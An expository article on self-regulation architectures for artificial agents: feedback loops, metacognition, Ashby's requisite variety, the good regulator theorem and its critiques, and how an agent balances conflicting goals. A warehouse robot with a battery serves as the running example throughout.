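# Self-regulation architectures for artificial agents

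## What does it mean for an agent to regulate itself?

An agent regulates itself when it sets, pursues and revises goals, checks its own state and progress, and corrects deviations. An agent is anything, whether a person, an animal or a machine, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A goal is a state that the agent works to bring about or keep. Most of this vocabulary comes from psychology. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) describes human self-regulation as how people select goals, stay on track toward them and correct for changes in the environment. An artificial agent that works unsupervised for hours also needs to do this, because the world keeps changing after the agent has made its plan.

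A warehouse robot must deliver parcels and keep its battery charged. If it always drives for fifty minutes and then charges for ten, whatever the battery gauge reads, it does not regulate itself. This timetable may work well for months, but it would not change if a cold morning drained the battery faster. If the gauge reading determines when and for how long the robot charges, the robot regulates itself, at least in this respect.

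### Self-control and supervision

Writers often use "self-regulation" and "self-control" interchangeably, but self-control is the narrower term. It applies when two goals conflict and a person has to advance one at the other's expense. The usual example is choosing between dessert now and health later, but choosing between helping a friend move house and resting at home also counts. The robot faces such a conflict when its charge is down to 20 percent and an urgent parcel comes in. When it recharges on a quiet night with no parcels waiting, it is regulating itself but not exercising self-control, because no other goal competes with charging.

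Supervision moves part of the work outside the agent. If an operator watches the battery gauge on a screen and sends the robot to the charger whenever the reading drops, the operator is the one who measures the charge, compares it with what it should be and acts on the difference. The feedback loop is the same as when the robot does this itself, which is why *Social influence and external feedback control in humans*, a 2024 paper, can describe one person's influence on another with the loop that psychologists use for self-regulation.

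A harder case is the robot that does all the measuring and correcting itself, but toward a charge level that an engineer typed in. William Powers, who founded a school of psychology called perceptual control theory, explained all behaviour through feedback. According to *To Mix or Not To Mix*, a paper on how to evaluate psychological therapies, he held that a process inside the organism sets the standard, whereas a human controller enters it in the servomechanisms of cybernetics. By that test the robot is closer to a thermostat than to an animal. The test is probably too strict for artificial agents, since people always fix at least some of their goals, and it seems more useful to treat goal-setting as a matter of degree. A robot that raises its charge level before a long shift, because it will have more parcels to carry, regulates itself more fully than one that only holds the level its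 engineer chose.

### The feedback loop

The simplest mechanism capable of any self-regulation is the negative feedback loop. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier adopted it from cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the science of communication and control. In *Principles of Feedback Control* (1998), they list its four elements: an input function, a reference value, a comparator and an output function.

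The input function is a sensor that brings information into the loop. Carver and Scheier treat it as equivalent to perception. In the robot's battery loop, it is the gauge.

The reference value is the state or standard that the loop tries to reach or maintain, such as a charge of 80 percent. In *Goals and Behavior*, a later chapter of the same book, Carver and Scheier call the term interchangeable with "goal" for most practical purposes. The same kind of loop can handle a reference value that changes from second to second, such as the target position of a robot that follows a moving trolley at a distance of two metres. Goals also come at different levels of abstraction. A robot lines up with the charger's contacts to reach 80 percent charge, and it needs that charge to be ready for the morning shift. In Powers's account, the output of a higher loop sets the reference values of the loops beneath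 it.

The comparator only computes the difference between the sensed state and the reference value. In the battery loop, this takes a single subtraction.

The output function acts on that difference, here by driving the robot to the charger and keeping it there for a certain time. The action changes the charge, the gauge measures the change, and the cycle starts again. Muraven points out that the agent also needs some idea of which actions will reduce the discrepancy, a requirement the list of parts leaves implicit. A robot that responded to a low battery by driving faster would have all four parts but still run out of charge.

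The loop is "negative" because its action opposes the deviation. Other loops enlarge a discrepancy, because their comparison point is something to get away from, such as a forklift in the robot's path. Alone, such a loop would keep the robot moving away indefinitely, so in practice a discrepancy-reducing loop limits it. For example, the robot escapes the forklift by heading for a particular free aisle.

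*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) claimed that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an agent can only reach a goal if signals from the goal direct its behaviour at some point. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the timetable robot may keep its battery charged for months without any such signal. But it does identify what the timetable lacks, a way to recover when conditions change.

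### The battery loop in numbers

Write r for the reference value, p for the sensed charge and e for the error, so that e = r − p. With r at 80 percent and p at 65, the error is 15 points. Now suppose that each correction removes a fraction k of whatever error there is. The next error is then

e(next) = (1 − k) × e

and after n corrections the error is (1 − k)ⁿ × 15. Everything depends on k. The table gives the charge, in percent, after each of the first three corrections. It assumes that k is the same when the robot has too much charge and must run some of it off.

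| k | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 87.5 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| 2 | 65 | 95 | 65 | 95 |
| 2.2 | 65 | 98 | 58.4 | 105.9 |

The error shrinks for any k between 0 and 2, because 1 − k then lies between −1 and 1. When k is below 1, the charge approaches 80 from underneath, and it does so more slowly when k is small. The robot needs four corrections to come within one point of the target when k is 0.5, and 26 when k is 0.1. When k is above 1, each correction overshoots, so the charge swings above and below 80. These swings die down if k is less than 2, stay the same size if k is exactly 2, and grow if k is greater than 2. The last figure in the table is a charge that no battery can reach, so a real robot would hit the limit of its battery and fail to recover. A negative k describes the robot that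 drives faster when its battery is low.

The value of k depends on both the agent and the world, so the designer doesn't set it alone. Suppose the robot's software is written for a charger that adds one point a minute. When the robot needs 15 points, it schedules 15 minutes and gains 15, so k is 1. Then the warehouse installs a charger that adds 2.2 points a minute, and nobody updates the software. The same 15 minutes now add 33 points, so k is 2.2 and a loop that used to work is unstable.

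The robot also uses up charge while it works. If it loses 3 points between one check and the next, the rule becomes e(next) = (1 − k) × e + 3, and the error settles at 3/k instead of zero. With k at 0.5, the robot ends up 6 points short at every check, at 74 percent. A loop this simple therefore tolerates a steady drain without fully cancelling it. The loop needs no information about the cause, because heavy parcels, a cold hall and a detour all lower the reading, and it responds the same way to each.

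Because the loop corrects errors without identifying their causes, it cannot detect a faulty gauge. If the gauge reads ten points too high, the loop will bring the reading to 80 while the true charge is 70, and the comparator will register no error. A feedback loop controls only the value it senses, so when that value is wrong, further corrections of the same kind cannot help, and something else has to check the sensor.

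### Regulating one's own thinking

The same problem arises inside an agent's reasoning. People misjudge how well they know something, or keep using an approach that isn't working. In the 1970s, the child psychologist John Flavell coined the term metacognition for the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025), a review of artificial metacognitive systems, sets out Flavell's distinction between knowledge about one's own cognition (knowing that one can solve a certain kind of equation), strategies for steering it (making up mnemonics) and metacognitive experiences (feeling that a word is on the tip of one's tongue). A person who notices that feeling can stop searching for the word and paraphrase.

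*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognitive processes into two or more levels, a structure that designers of AI systems still use. The object level does the ordinary work, which for an artificial agent means perceiving, planning and acting in its environment. The meta-level monitors and controls the object level, which Nelson and Narens compared to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the object level. Through control, it starts an activity, lets it continue, ends it, or replaces the process by which the object level works. Control by itself returns no information, so the meta-level must also monitor the object level.

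The relation must be asymmetric, with the meta-level containing a model of the object level but not the reverse. Nelson and Narens gave examples of arrangements that do not qualify. A time traveller who can watch history but not change it has monitoring without control. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither serves as the other's meta-level.

The robot's route planner belongs to the object level. Suppose it normally finds a route in two seconds, but one morning pallets block several aisles and it is still searching after forty. A meta-level that tracks planning time would detect the delay (monitoring), then stop the search and switch to a cruder method, such as following the outer aisle (control). Monitoring means collecting and evaluating information about the agent's own progress, performance or reasoning. The change of method is a correction,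 a term that also covers changes of action, plan or goal in response to a detected deviation. Researchers disagree about whether the monitor has to be a separate part of the agent.

The battery loop, by contrast, involves no metacognition, although the battery is part of the robot. Nolte and colleagues call a system cognitive if it uses models of other systems to interact with them, and metacognitive if it "exploits self-models in its interaction with itself". They count only the computational system as the self, so an agent's model of its own body belongs to the object level. Their definition is useful because one can apply it to a machine without first settling whether the machine is conscious. It is one of many proposals, and they complain that authors in the field use different words for the same thing and the same word for different things.

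Nelson and Narens describe a student preparing for an exam who uses a feedback loop to regulate their own learning. The student first decides how well they need to learn each item. Nelson and Narens call this the norm of study, and it serves as the loop's reference value. After some work on an item, the student judges how well they have learned it. If the judgment falls short of the norm, the student spends more time on the item or changes strategy. Otherwise, they move on.

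The weak point is the judgment. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied each item at their own pace and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. They then recalled 49 percent. They had stopped studying when they felt sure of the material, well before they knew it, much as the robot with the faulty gauge stops at a reading of 80. One likely cause is that people test themselves while the item is still in short-term memory, where recall is easy. Preliminary results by Dunlosky and Nelson suggested that a short delay before the judgment makes it more accurate.

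Because introspection can mislead in this way, Nelson and Narens treated it as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, studying its distortions rather than accepting what it shows as perfectly valid, as early astronomers did. They also insisted that even a distorted reading matters, because the system acts on it. Participants in their experiment studied each item only once, and they noted that people do learn things thoroughly in everyday life, so the 49 percent should not be taken as a general measure of human self-knowledge.

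### From cybernetics to AI

The feedback loop came into this field from wartime engineering. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback. Rosenblueth contributed physiology. He had worked closely with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar steady. *Homeostasis*, a history of that idea, credits the 1943 paper with helping to link such processes to engineers' feedback systems. Psychologists followed in 1960, when George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. In *Discrepancy-Reducing Feedback Processes in Behavior*, Carver and Scheier (1998) name them as the first to argue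 that feedback matters in large-scale human behaviour, and count themselves in the second generation. AI researchers then drew on the psychologists, chiefly through cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for memory, decision and learning in which a programmer can set up many different tasks. In a review, Nolte and colleagues found 36 architectures that keep a record of their own processing. Many were inspired directly by human cognition and did not build on earlier architectures, so the review judges that their builders kept repeating work already done. Muraven proposed a whole design for safe agents on the human model, based partly on findings that psychologists now dispute.

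## Which control functions does an agent need, and can the need be proved?

The battery loop is enough when the robot has one goal, an accurate gauge and an action that works. Most agents have a harder job. We can find out what else they need by starting with a warehouse in which nothing changes and making it more difficult step by step.

### Adding difficulties one at a time

In the unchanging warehouse, every trip uses the same charge and every aisle is open, so the robot only has to carry out the steps of a timetable in order. Roboticists call this function acting.

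If the temperature varies, a trip may use 8 points of charge on some days and 14 on others. To handle this disturbance, the robot has to observe its charge and adjust its charging time, as the feedback loop does.

A robot that must deliver parcels as well as keep its battery charged needs some way of choosing when the two goals conflict, even if it is only a fixed rule such as "below 15 percent, always charge". With several parcels, the order of its actions also matters, and working out that order before acting is called planning. For example, the robot can save a trip by charging when its deliveries take it past the dock.

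Feedback may also arrive late. If the gauge lags ten minutes behind the battery and the charger adds a point a minute, a robot that leaves when the gauge reads 80 actually has a charge of 90. To stop charging at the right moment, it has to predict the true charge. Prediction also lets an agent act before any error occurs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, use the example of a cow. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body generate more heat. But in icy wind, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because the nerves in its skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby call pure error correction "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it can only begin after an error has occurred.

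Predictions depend on a model, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the robot expects each trip to use 10 points of charge and plans six trips on a charge of 80. Then the warehouse gets a rougher floor, each trip uses 14 points, and the robot runs out of charge during the sixth. Its gauge was accurate throughout, but it lacked a way to compare the predicted charge with the actual charge after each trip (monitoring) and a way to revise its estimate (learning).

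Finally, planning takes time. Six parcels can go out in 720 different orders and ten parcels in more than 3.6 million, and the robot cannot hold up the lorries while it compares them all. It has to decide when to stop planning and accept the best plan so far. AI researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about how much reasoning to do.

Published lists of control functions look similar. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) summarises a survey by the roboticists Félix Ingrand and Malik Ghallab, who name six functions a robot needs for deliberate action: planning, acting, monitoring, observing, goal reasoning and learning.

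| Difficulty | Function it calls for | Nearest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carrying out steps | Acting |
| Disturbance | Sensing the state, correcting errors | Observing, acting |
| Several goals | Choosing a goal, ordering actions | Goal reasoning, planning |
| Delayed feedback | Prediction | Planning |
| Wrong model | Checking predictions, revising the model | Monitoring, learning |
| Limited time | Deciding how long to think | None |

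Prediction is not a separate function among the six because planning already relies on it. Metareasoning is missing too, although Ingrand and Ghallab acknowledge that a robot must balance time spent deliberating against time spent acting. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner also describe a European robotics roadmap that instead lists action, interpretation, envisioning, learning and reasoning. The lists differ mostly in how they group the functions, so the number of entries matters little.

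Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, start from autonomy instead. They hold that an autonomous system has its own goals, which requires internal motivation and a sense of what is good or bad for the system. It also monitors whether its behaviour matches its intention and whether it is carrying out that behaviour as intended. In animals they find two interrelated layers of control, one that keeps vital variables such as temperature in range and one that handles learning, memory and flexible interaction with the environment. Much of this matches the list above, but the warehouse's owner supplies the robot's goals, so adding difficulties to the warehouse never gives the robot goals of its own. On their proposed scale, a robot that chooses between charging and delivering has made some progress, and one that develops new goals has made more.

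### Requisite variety

So far, the only argument for each function is that the robot does badly without it. The need for sensing and responding can also be proved. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, described regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds with an action, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of the two.

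Suppose the robot starts each night at 80 percent. The night's work drains 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, after which the robot can take a short charge of 10 points or a long one of 30. It ends the night with one of these charges:

| Drain | Short charge | Long charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 | 70 | 90 |
| 30 | 60 | 80 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 |

If the robot takes the short charge after the two lighter drains and the long charge after the two heavier ones, it always ends at 80 or 70. No strategy can reduce these two outcomes to one. The figures in each column are all different, so each action can produce a given outcome after only one of the drains. Two actions can therefore produce the same outcome after at most two drains, so four drains lead to at least two outcomes. With four charges, of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, the robot could end every night at 80.

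This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the general form as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's actions and V(E) that of the outcomes, all on a logarithmic scale. In the example, four drains make 2 bits and two actions make 1, so at least 1 bit remains, which means two outcomes. K stands for passive buffering. Insulation around the battery reduces the effect of the cold without sensing anything, as a tortoise's shell reduces the effect of a bite.

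The law is a fact about tables, so it holds whatever sensors or motors a robot has. It also covers information. A robot with four charging times still fails if it chooses among them without knowing the battery drain, and Ashby showed that a regulator can remove no more variety than its information about the disturbance allows. However, the law only sets a minimum. A robot with plenty of actions and information may still choose the wrong action, such as driving faster when its battery is low.

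### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby went further and claimed that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Write S for the state of the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome, which S and R determine together. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

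Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

The proof is short. Suppose three drains are equally likely, and each has a charging time that brings the battery to exactly 80. After two of the drains, the robot picks the right time. After the third, it tosses a coin between the right time and one that leaves the battery at 70. The battery ends at 80 with probability 5/6 and at 70 with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the final charge is 0.65 bits. If the robot always picks the right time, the entropy falls to zero. (*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 post, works through an abstract example with the same probabilities.) A similar improvement is possible whenever a regulator's responses to one state lead to different outcomes, because moving probability towards the more likely outcome always lowers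 the entropy. So an optimal regulator produces only one outcome for each state. It might still choose randomly between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set this aside as unnecessary complexity. The response is then a function of the state, R = h(S), which is what they mean by a model.

Conant and Ashby concluded that both the brain and the designer of an airport's traffic control must build models of what they regulate. Their slogan, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, denies that the theorem has any bearing on consciousness but fully accepts that regulation needs internal models.

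The theorem supports much less than that. Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators, the needlessly complex ones, are not models. They also used "model" in a very weak sense. If a charger cuts off by itself at 80 percent, the robot's best response is to dock and stay docked, whatever its charge. This constant response counts as a model because it is a function of the state, but nobody could learn anything about the battery from it. The 2024 post makes the same objection and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that shows little about models.

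The theorem also defines success oddly. A robot whose battery is always flat has an outcome entropy of zero, so it counts as perfectly regulated. As John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the proof also lets the regulator observe the system's state directly. An agent with perfect information doesn't need to reconstruct that state, but most real agents must infer it from partial evidence. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post prompted by Wentworth's, calls the main theorem "correct but trivial". That seems fair for the theorem as proved, but not for the question behind it.

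### Robots without a world model

Rodney Brooks's robots are the obvious counterexample to the slogan. At MIT in the mid-1980s, Brooks rejected the usual design, in which a robot builds a model of its surroundings, plans on the model and then acts. In his subsumption architecture, several simple behaviours run at the same time, each with its own path from sensors to motors. An early robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest kept it away from obstacles, the middle one made it wander at random, and the highest detected distant places and steered towards them. A higher layer could suppress a lower one's signals, but if the higher layer failed, the lower ones kept working. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can consult it through its sensors instead of storing a copy.

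Of the functions listed above, Allen worked without planning and learning, and fixed wiring settled conflicts between its goals. It did have monitoring, although no separate component did the checking. The highest layer tracked the robot's progress by measuring how far its wheels had turned.

Allen therefore contradicts the slogan only if "model" means something like a map. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a robot that turns left whenever a wall is on its right already has a response that depends on the state of the world. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) discuss similar cases from artificial life research, such as Valentino Braitenberg's simple vehicles, and propose a different way to resolve the contradiction.

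A small example illustrates the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. A robot's battery has four levels, from 0 (flat) to 3 (full). An hour of work lowers the charge by one level, and an hour on the charger raises it by one unless the battery is already full. The robot has no gauge and alternates between an hour of work and an hour of charging. It succeeds if the battery never goes flat. If it starts a working hour at level 2, it starts the charging hour at level 1 and the next working hour at level 2 again. The system therefore never leaves the set of pairs (working, 2) and (charging, 1), and the battery is not flat in either pair. Virgo and colleagues call this a regulating set, and they define a good regulator as an agent for which such a set exists.

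An observer can use the set to attribute beliefs to the robot. About to work, it "believes" that the battery is at level 2, and about to charge, that it is at level 1. In general, the belief that goes with an internal state x is the collection of all environment states y that occur with x in the regulating set R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

Under the theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with what it does and senses, and that always imply that its goal is met. The theorem does not depend on Conant and Ashby's assumptions about simplicity or perfect information, but it covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

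These beliefs depend on the observer. An observer can add the pairs (working, 3), (charging, 2) and (charging, 3) to the set without any risk of a flat battery, and the robot about to work then "believes" only that the level is 2 or 3. The robot also follows a timetable, so it does not regulate itself in the sense of the previous section. Virgo and colleagues accept such cases. Their examples range from a doorstop, which has a single state and therefore a single unchanging belief, to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They conclude that a model in their sense may be trivial, and that Conant and Ashby were wrong to tell designers to begin by building one.

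### When memory becomes necessary

Even if every successful agent has a model, the model may be trivial. Wentworth gives four conditions under which it has to be substantial: the agent must make optimal decisions, it must receive some information before it needs to use it, storing information must use up resources, and later information must be able to change which decision the agent faces.

Suppose the robot hears at six in the morning which aisles the staff are likely to block, but learns only at noon where its parcels are going. Any aisle might matter by then, so it cannot safely forget any of them. It also should not store the whole announcement, since most of the wording is irrelevant. Wentworth proves that the smallest memory that still allows optimal decisions holds exactly the probabilities of the possible states, given what the agent has heard, in some encoding. This also explains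 how Allen managed, since most of what it needed to know was in front of its sensors when it needed it.

Few real agents are optimal, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the result for agents that only do well on average. The paper measures an agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance, over families of tasks that involve predicting the effects of actions. If average regret is low and enough of the tasks have clearly better and worse answers, the agent must carry internal state that distinguishes between situations with different predictions.

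Control engineers have an older and more specific result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances exactly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For a constant disturbance, this copy is a running total of past errors. The simple battery loop, which settled 6 points short under a steady drain, has no such total. If the robot kept one and also charged for longer as it grew, the total would stop growing only when the error reached zero.

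Ruffini's own theorem aims to cover any regulator, linear or not. It compares two records of the world's behaviour, one with the regulator switched on and one with it off, and measures each by the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce it. The difference is the gap Δ. A second quantity, M, is the number of bits that knowing the regulator's program saves in describing the world. Assuming that each extra bit makes a program half as probable, Ruffini proves that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most

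C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. He infers that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator carries little information about the world.

This inference looks too strong. If the robot never docks, its charge varies with the weather and the wear on its motors, and the record might take 1,000 bits to describe. If it stays docked at the charger that cuts off at 80 percent, the record is a row of 80s. The gap is close to 1,000 bits, yet a regulator that only ever gives the command "dock" has a program of a few bits, so it can share no more than a few bits of information with the battery, the weather or anything else. Ruffini's inequality still holds, because it only sets an upper limit on each pair's probability. But every pair's probability is already limited to about 2^(−Δ), whatever its M, because the world's program must be long enough to produce the messy record.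 The inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer pairs that share more information. A large gap is good evidence that the regulator makes a difference, but much weaker evidence that it contains a model.

### What the theorems require

The need for sensing and varied responses has the firmest support. It follows from the law of requisite variety whenever passive buffering is too weak to keep the outcome acceptable. If Wentworth's conditions hold, the agent must also remember what it has learned about the world. A linear controller needs a running total of its errors if it must cancel a constant disturbance exactly.

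Conant and Ashby partly support the claim that an agent needs to learn. They note that if the statistics of the system change slowly, the best mapping from states to responses changes with them. Something then has to update the mapping, but their theorem doesn't require the agent to do it. An engineer could reprogram the agent periodically instead.

The case for planning rests on engineering. Computing a route when a robot needs one takes far fewer resources than storing a response to every situation, since a warehouse with only 20 aisles, each either open or blocked, has more than a million possible layouts. In principle such a table could replace a planner, and Ruffini says explicitly that his result does not show that a regulator contains a planner as a distinct part. The case for metareasoning is similar, since a fixed time limit on planning would sometimes work, but less well. Choosing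 between goals hardly comes up in these proofs, because they take the standard of success as given. In Virgo and colleagues' framework, the observer decides what counts as the agent's goal.

None of these results requires a separate monitoring module. They constrain what an agent does or what information it carries, and an agent with a distinct monitor can be identical in both respects to one whose checks are spread through the rest of its program. Gomila and Müller insist on self-monitoring, but they favour designs in which control emerges from many interacting parts without a central executive.

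An agent needs the information that a monitor would use. No module, separate or otherwise, could tell from a reading of 80 alone that the robot's battery gauge is faulty. To detect the fault, the robot needs a second source of information, such as the distance it has driven since its last charge.

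## How can an agent balance conflicting goals?

A rule such as "below 15 percent, always charge" settles a conflict in advance, but it doesn't help the robot at 20 percent, when two lorries are about to leave and a long night shift lies ahead. Giving each goal its own feedback loop and letting both act can be even worse. Delivering drains the battery, so the battery loop sends the robot to the charger. Parcels then pile up, so the delivery loop sends it out again. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, warns that progress on one goal can undo progress on another in this way, leaving a system that seems balanced while it wastes its resources.

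### Several goals at the top

In that paper and his earlier one on safe agents, Muraven proposes that artificial agents copy how people handle such conflicts. In his design, as in Powers's account, goals form a hierarchy. For example, a person texts someone they have just met to make a friend, and wants a friend to feel connected to others. At the top are a few goals that serve no further goal. For people, Muraven uses a published list of five clusters: morality and spirituality, personal growth, avoidance of harm, relatedness, and competence. He thinks the exact list matters less than having several top-level goals that conflict with each other and match what humans want.

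These top-level goals are independent, so none is a means to another. The wishes to explore and to be safe will sometimes conflict, and then no compromise can fully satisfy both. Muraven suggests building each goal as a separate agent within one decision-making body.

To act, the agent selects one goal. It chooses mainly by how much it values the outcome and how likely it thinks success is, but habit, cues in the surroundings and how near the goal is in time also influence the choice. An action that serves two goals at once has an advantage, though it often serves each less efficiently than an action aimed at that goal alone. For example, students who revise in a group also get company, but they may learn less than they would alone.

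Once the agent selects a goal, it suppresses the others so that passing temptations don't distract it. Four things can end its pursuit of that goal. First, the agent may achieve the goal. A goal like "having a successful career" has no clear end point, so the agent has to check for completion at a middle level of the hierarchy, such as passing an exam. Second, progress may stop or become too slow, which the agent can detect only if it has an expected rate of progress. It should then look for another route before giving up, as when someone trying to help an injured person behind a locked door tries the window. The higher the goal is in the hierarchy, the longer the agent should keep looking. Third, a cue may displace the goal, as when a phone chimes and a writer stops writing. Finally, the goal may lose priority simply because the agent has pursued it for a long time, an effect called goal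 fatigue, which is the most unusual part of the design.

Muraven describes the design without equations or simulations, and he admits that models of goal switching need a more formal description. We have to supply numerical values to see how well the design works.

### Value, expectancy and delay

For selecting goals, Muraven recommends temporal motivation theory, which Steel and König (2006) assembled from four older theories of motivation. Its simple form is

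Utility = (Expectancy × Value) / (Z + Γ(T − t))

Expectancy is the perceived probability of the outcome, and value is the satisfaction it should bring. T − t is the delay before the outcome. Γ is the agent's sensitivity to delay, which in people is close to impulsiveness. The constant Z keeps utility from becoming infinite when the delay is zero.

Suppose Z is 1 and Γ is 0.1 per minute. Getting a parcel onto a lorry has a value of 10 and an expectancy of 0.9, and the reward comes when the lorry leaves. A charging session has a value of 6 and always succeeds, and its reward comes after 20 minutes, so its utility is 6/3 = 2. An hour before the lorry leaves, delivery has a utility of 9/7, or about 1.3, so the robot charges. With 40 minutes to go, the utility of delivery has risen to only 1.8, so the robot starts another session. With 20 minutes to go, it reaches 3 and the robot sets off, but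 it will miss the lorry if fetching and loading the parcel takes 25 minutes.

The formula is meant to produce this result, because Steel and König wanted to describe human motivation and procrastination is their main example. A robot that uses the formula will also procrastinate, unless Γ is small or the formula's deadline is the latest time at which the robot can start.

The full version of the theory treats gains and losses separately:

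Utility = Σ E⁺V⁺ / (Z + Γ⁺(T − t)) + Σ E⁻V⁻ / (Z + Γ⁻(T − t))

The first sum covers the possible gains and the second the possible losses, whose values are negative. E and V are now distorted as people distort them, so small probabilities count for more than they should and a loss outweighs a gain of the same size. Some of this may be useful for a robot. Running flat in the middle of an aisle is unlikely but would be a large loss, and the distorted formula makes the robot more careful about it. Steel and König gave gains and losses separate Γs because it was still unsettled when they wrote whether people discount losses faster or more slowly than gains.

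At least one study has tested the theory directly on behaviour. In *Only a matter of time?*, Janson, Wenker and Bäulke (2024) followed 127 psychology students in Germany as they prepared for a statistics exam with tutoring software that logged their activity. When they first logged in, the students rated their expectancy, the value they placed on the material and their self-control. Janson and colleagues used these ratings and the time left before the exam to calculate a motivation score for each of 2,351 days of study. The score predicted how long students worked each day, but mostly because it included the nearness of the exam. The personal ratings contributed little, so the study supports the delay term far more than the rest of the formula. However, the students gave their ratings only once, so the study could not detect the effect of a change in expectancy or value during the semester.

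### Updating priorities

Muraven regards temporal motivation theory as too static because it accounts for approaching deadlines but not for an agent's progress or for how one goal affects another. He therefore adds the multiple-goal pursuit model, which Ballard and colleagues extended in 2016. For each goal, this model continually recalculates the gap between the current and desired states, the resources the goal requires, and the resources available. These determine how strongly the agent is motivated to act on that goal at that moment.

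Suppose that at nine o'clock a robot has six parcels to load onto a lorry that leaves at ten. Each parcel takes five minutes, so loading needs 30 of the 60 minutes available. The robot also has until noon to make up a ten-point shortfall in its battery charge, which takes ten minutes, so it can safely charge first. But if someone blocks an aisle and each parcel takes ten minutes, loading needs the whole hour and should come first, even though the number of parcels, their value and the deadline haven't changed. If each parcel took 15 minutes, the robot could not load all six in time and would have to load only four or spend the time on something else.

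Muraven gives the example of a person who runs out of nails while building a shed. Buying nails becomes the top priority, but if the shop is closed, painting the trim replaces it. He reports that the extended model predicted people's decisions in varying circumstances, but he thinks it still omits some important factors. He also wants a top-down assessment that considers what each choice means for the agent as a whole, given its history and plans. He doesn't explain how to combine this assessment with the moment-to-moment updating. This is a serious gap, because the two will rank goals differently whenever something urgent is unimportant.

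### Goal fatigue

Unlike these mechanisms, goal fatigue stops an agent even when it is making good progress on a goal it values highly. The longer the agent suppresses its other goals, the weaker the suppression becomes, until one of them takes over. Muraven distinguishes this from impatience because it applies even when the activity is pleasant and going well. People eventually stop working, playing video games or even taking heroin, at least for a while. He bases the idea on ego depletion, the disputed finding that exerting self-control impairs later self-control, but a programmer can build goal fatigue into a machine whether or not people have it.

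In the simplest version, each goal has a strength and the robot pursues the stronger one. For example, delivery might start at 0.8 and charging at 0.5, with each step lowering the active goal's strength by 0.05. After six steps, both goals are at 0.5 and the robot keeps delivering. After the seventh, delivery falls to 0.45 and the robot turns towards the charger.

The next few steps depend on how the inactive goal's strength changes. Suppose it rises by 0.05 per step until it is back at its starting value.

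| After step | Delivery | Charging | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Delivery |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Charging |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Delivery |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Charging |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Delivery |

If a robot turns round at every step between the charger and the lorries, it reaches neither. A heating thermostat would have the same problem if it switched on and off at exactly 20 degrees, so manufacturers make it switch on at, say, 19 and off at 21.

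The robot can use a similar margin. Suppose it changes goals only when the inactive goal leads by at least 0.2. It then delivers for ten steps, until the strengths are 0.3 and 0.5. While it charges, charging loses 0.05 per step and delivery gains 0.05, so after four steps delivery leads by 0.2 and the robot goes back to work. From then on it spends four steps on each goal. In general, each turn lasts

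2m / (f + r)

steps, where m is the margin, f is the fatigue per step and r is the recovery per step. If the drive to the charger takes three of the four steps, only one is left for charging. A margin of 0.4 makes each turn eight steps long and leaves five for charging, but it also makes the robot slower to respond to a change in either goal's strength. The margin is a simple form of commitment, which means holding to a chosen goal or plan until a stated condition releases it.

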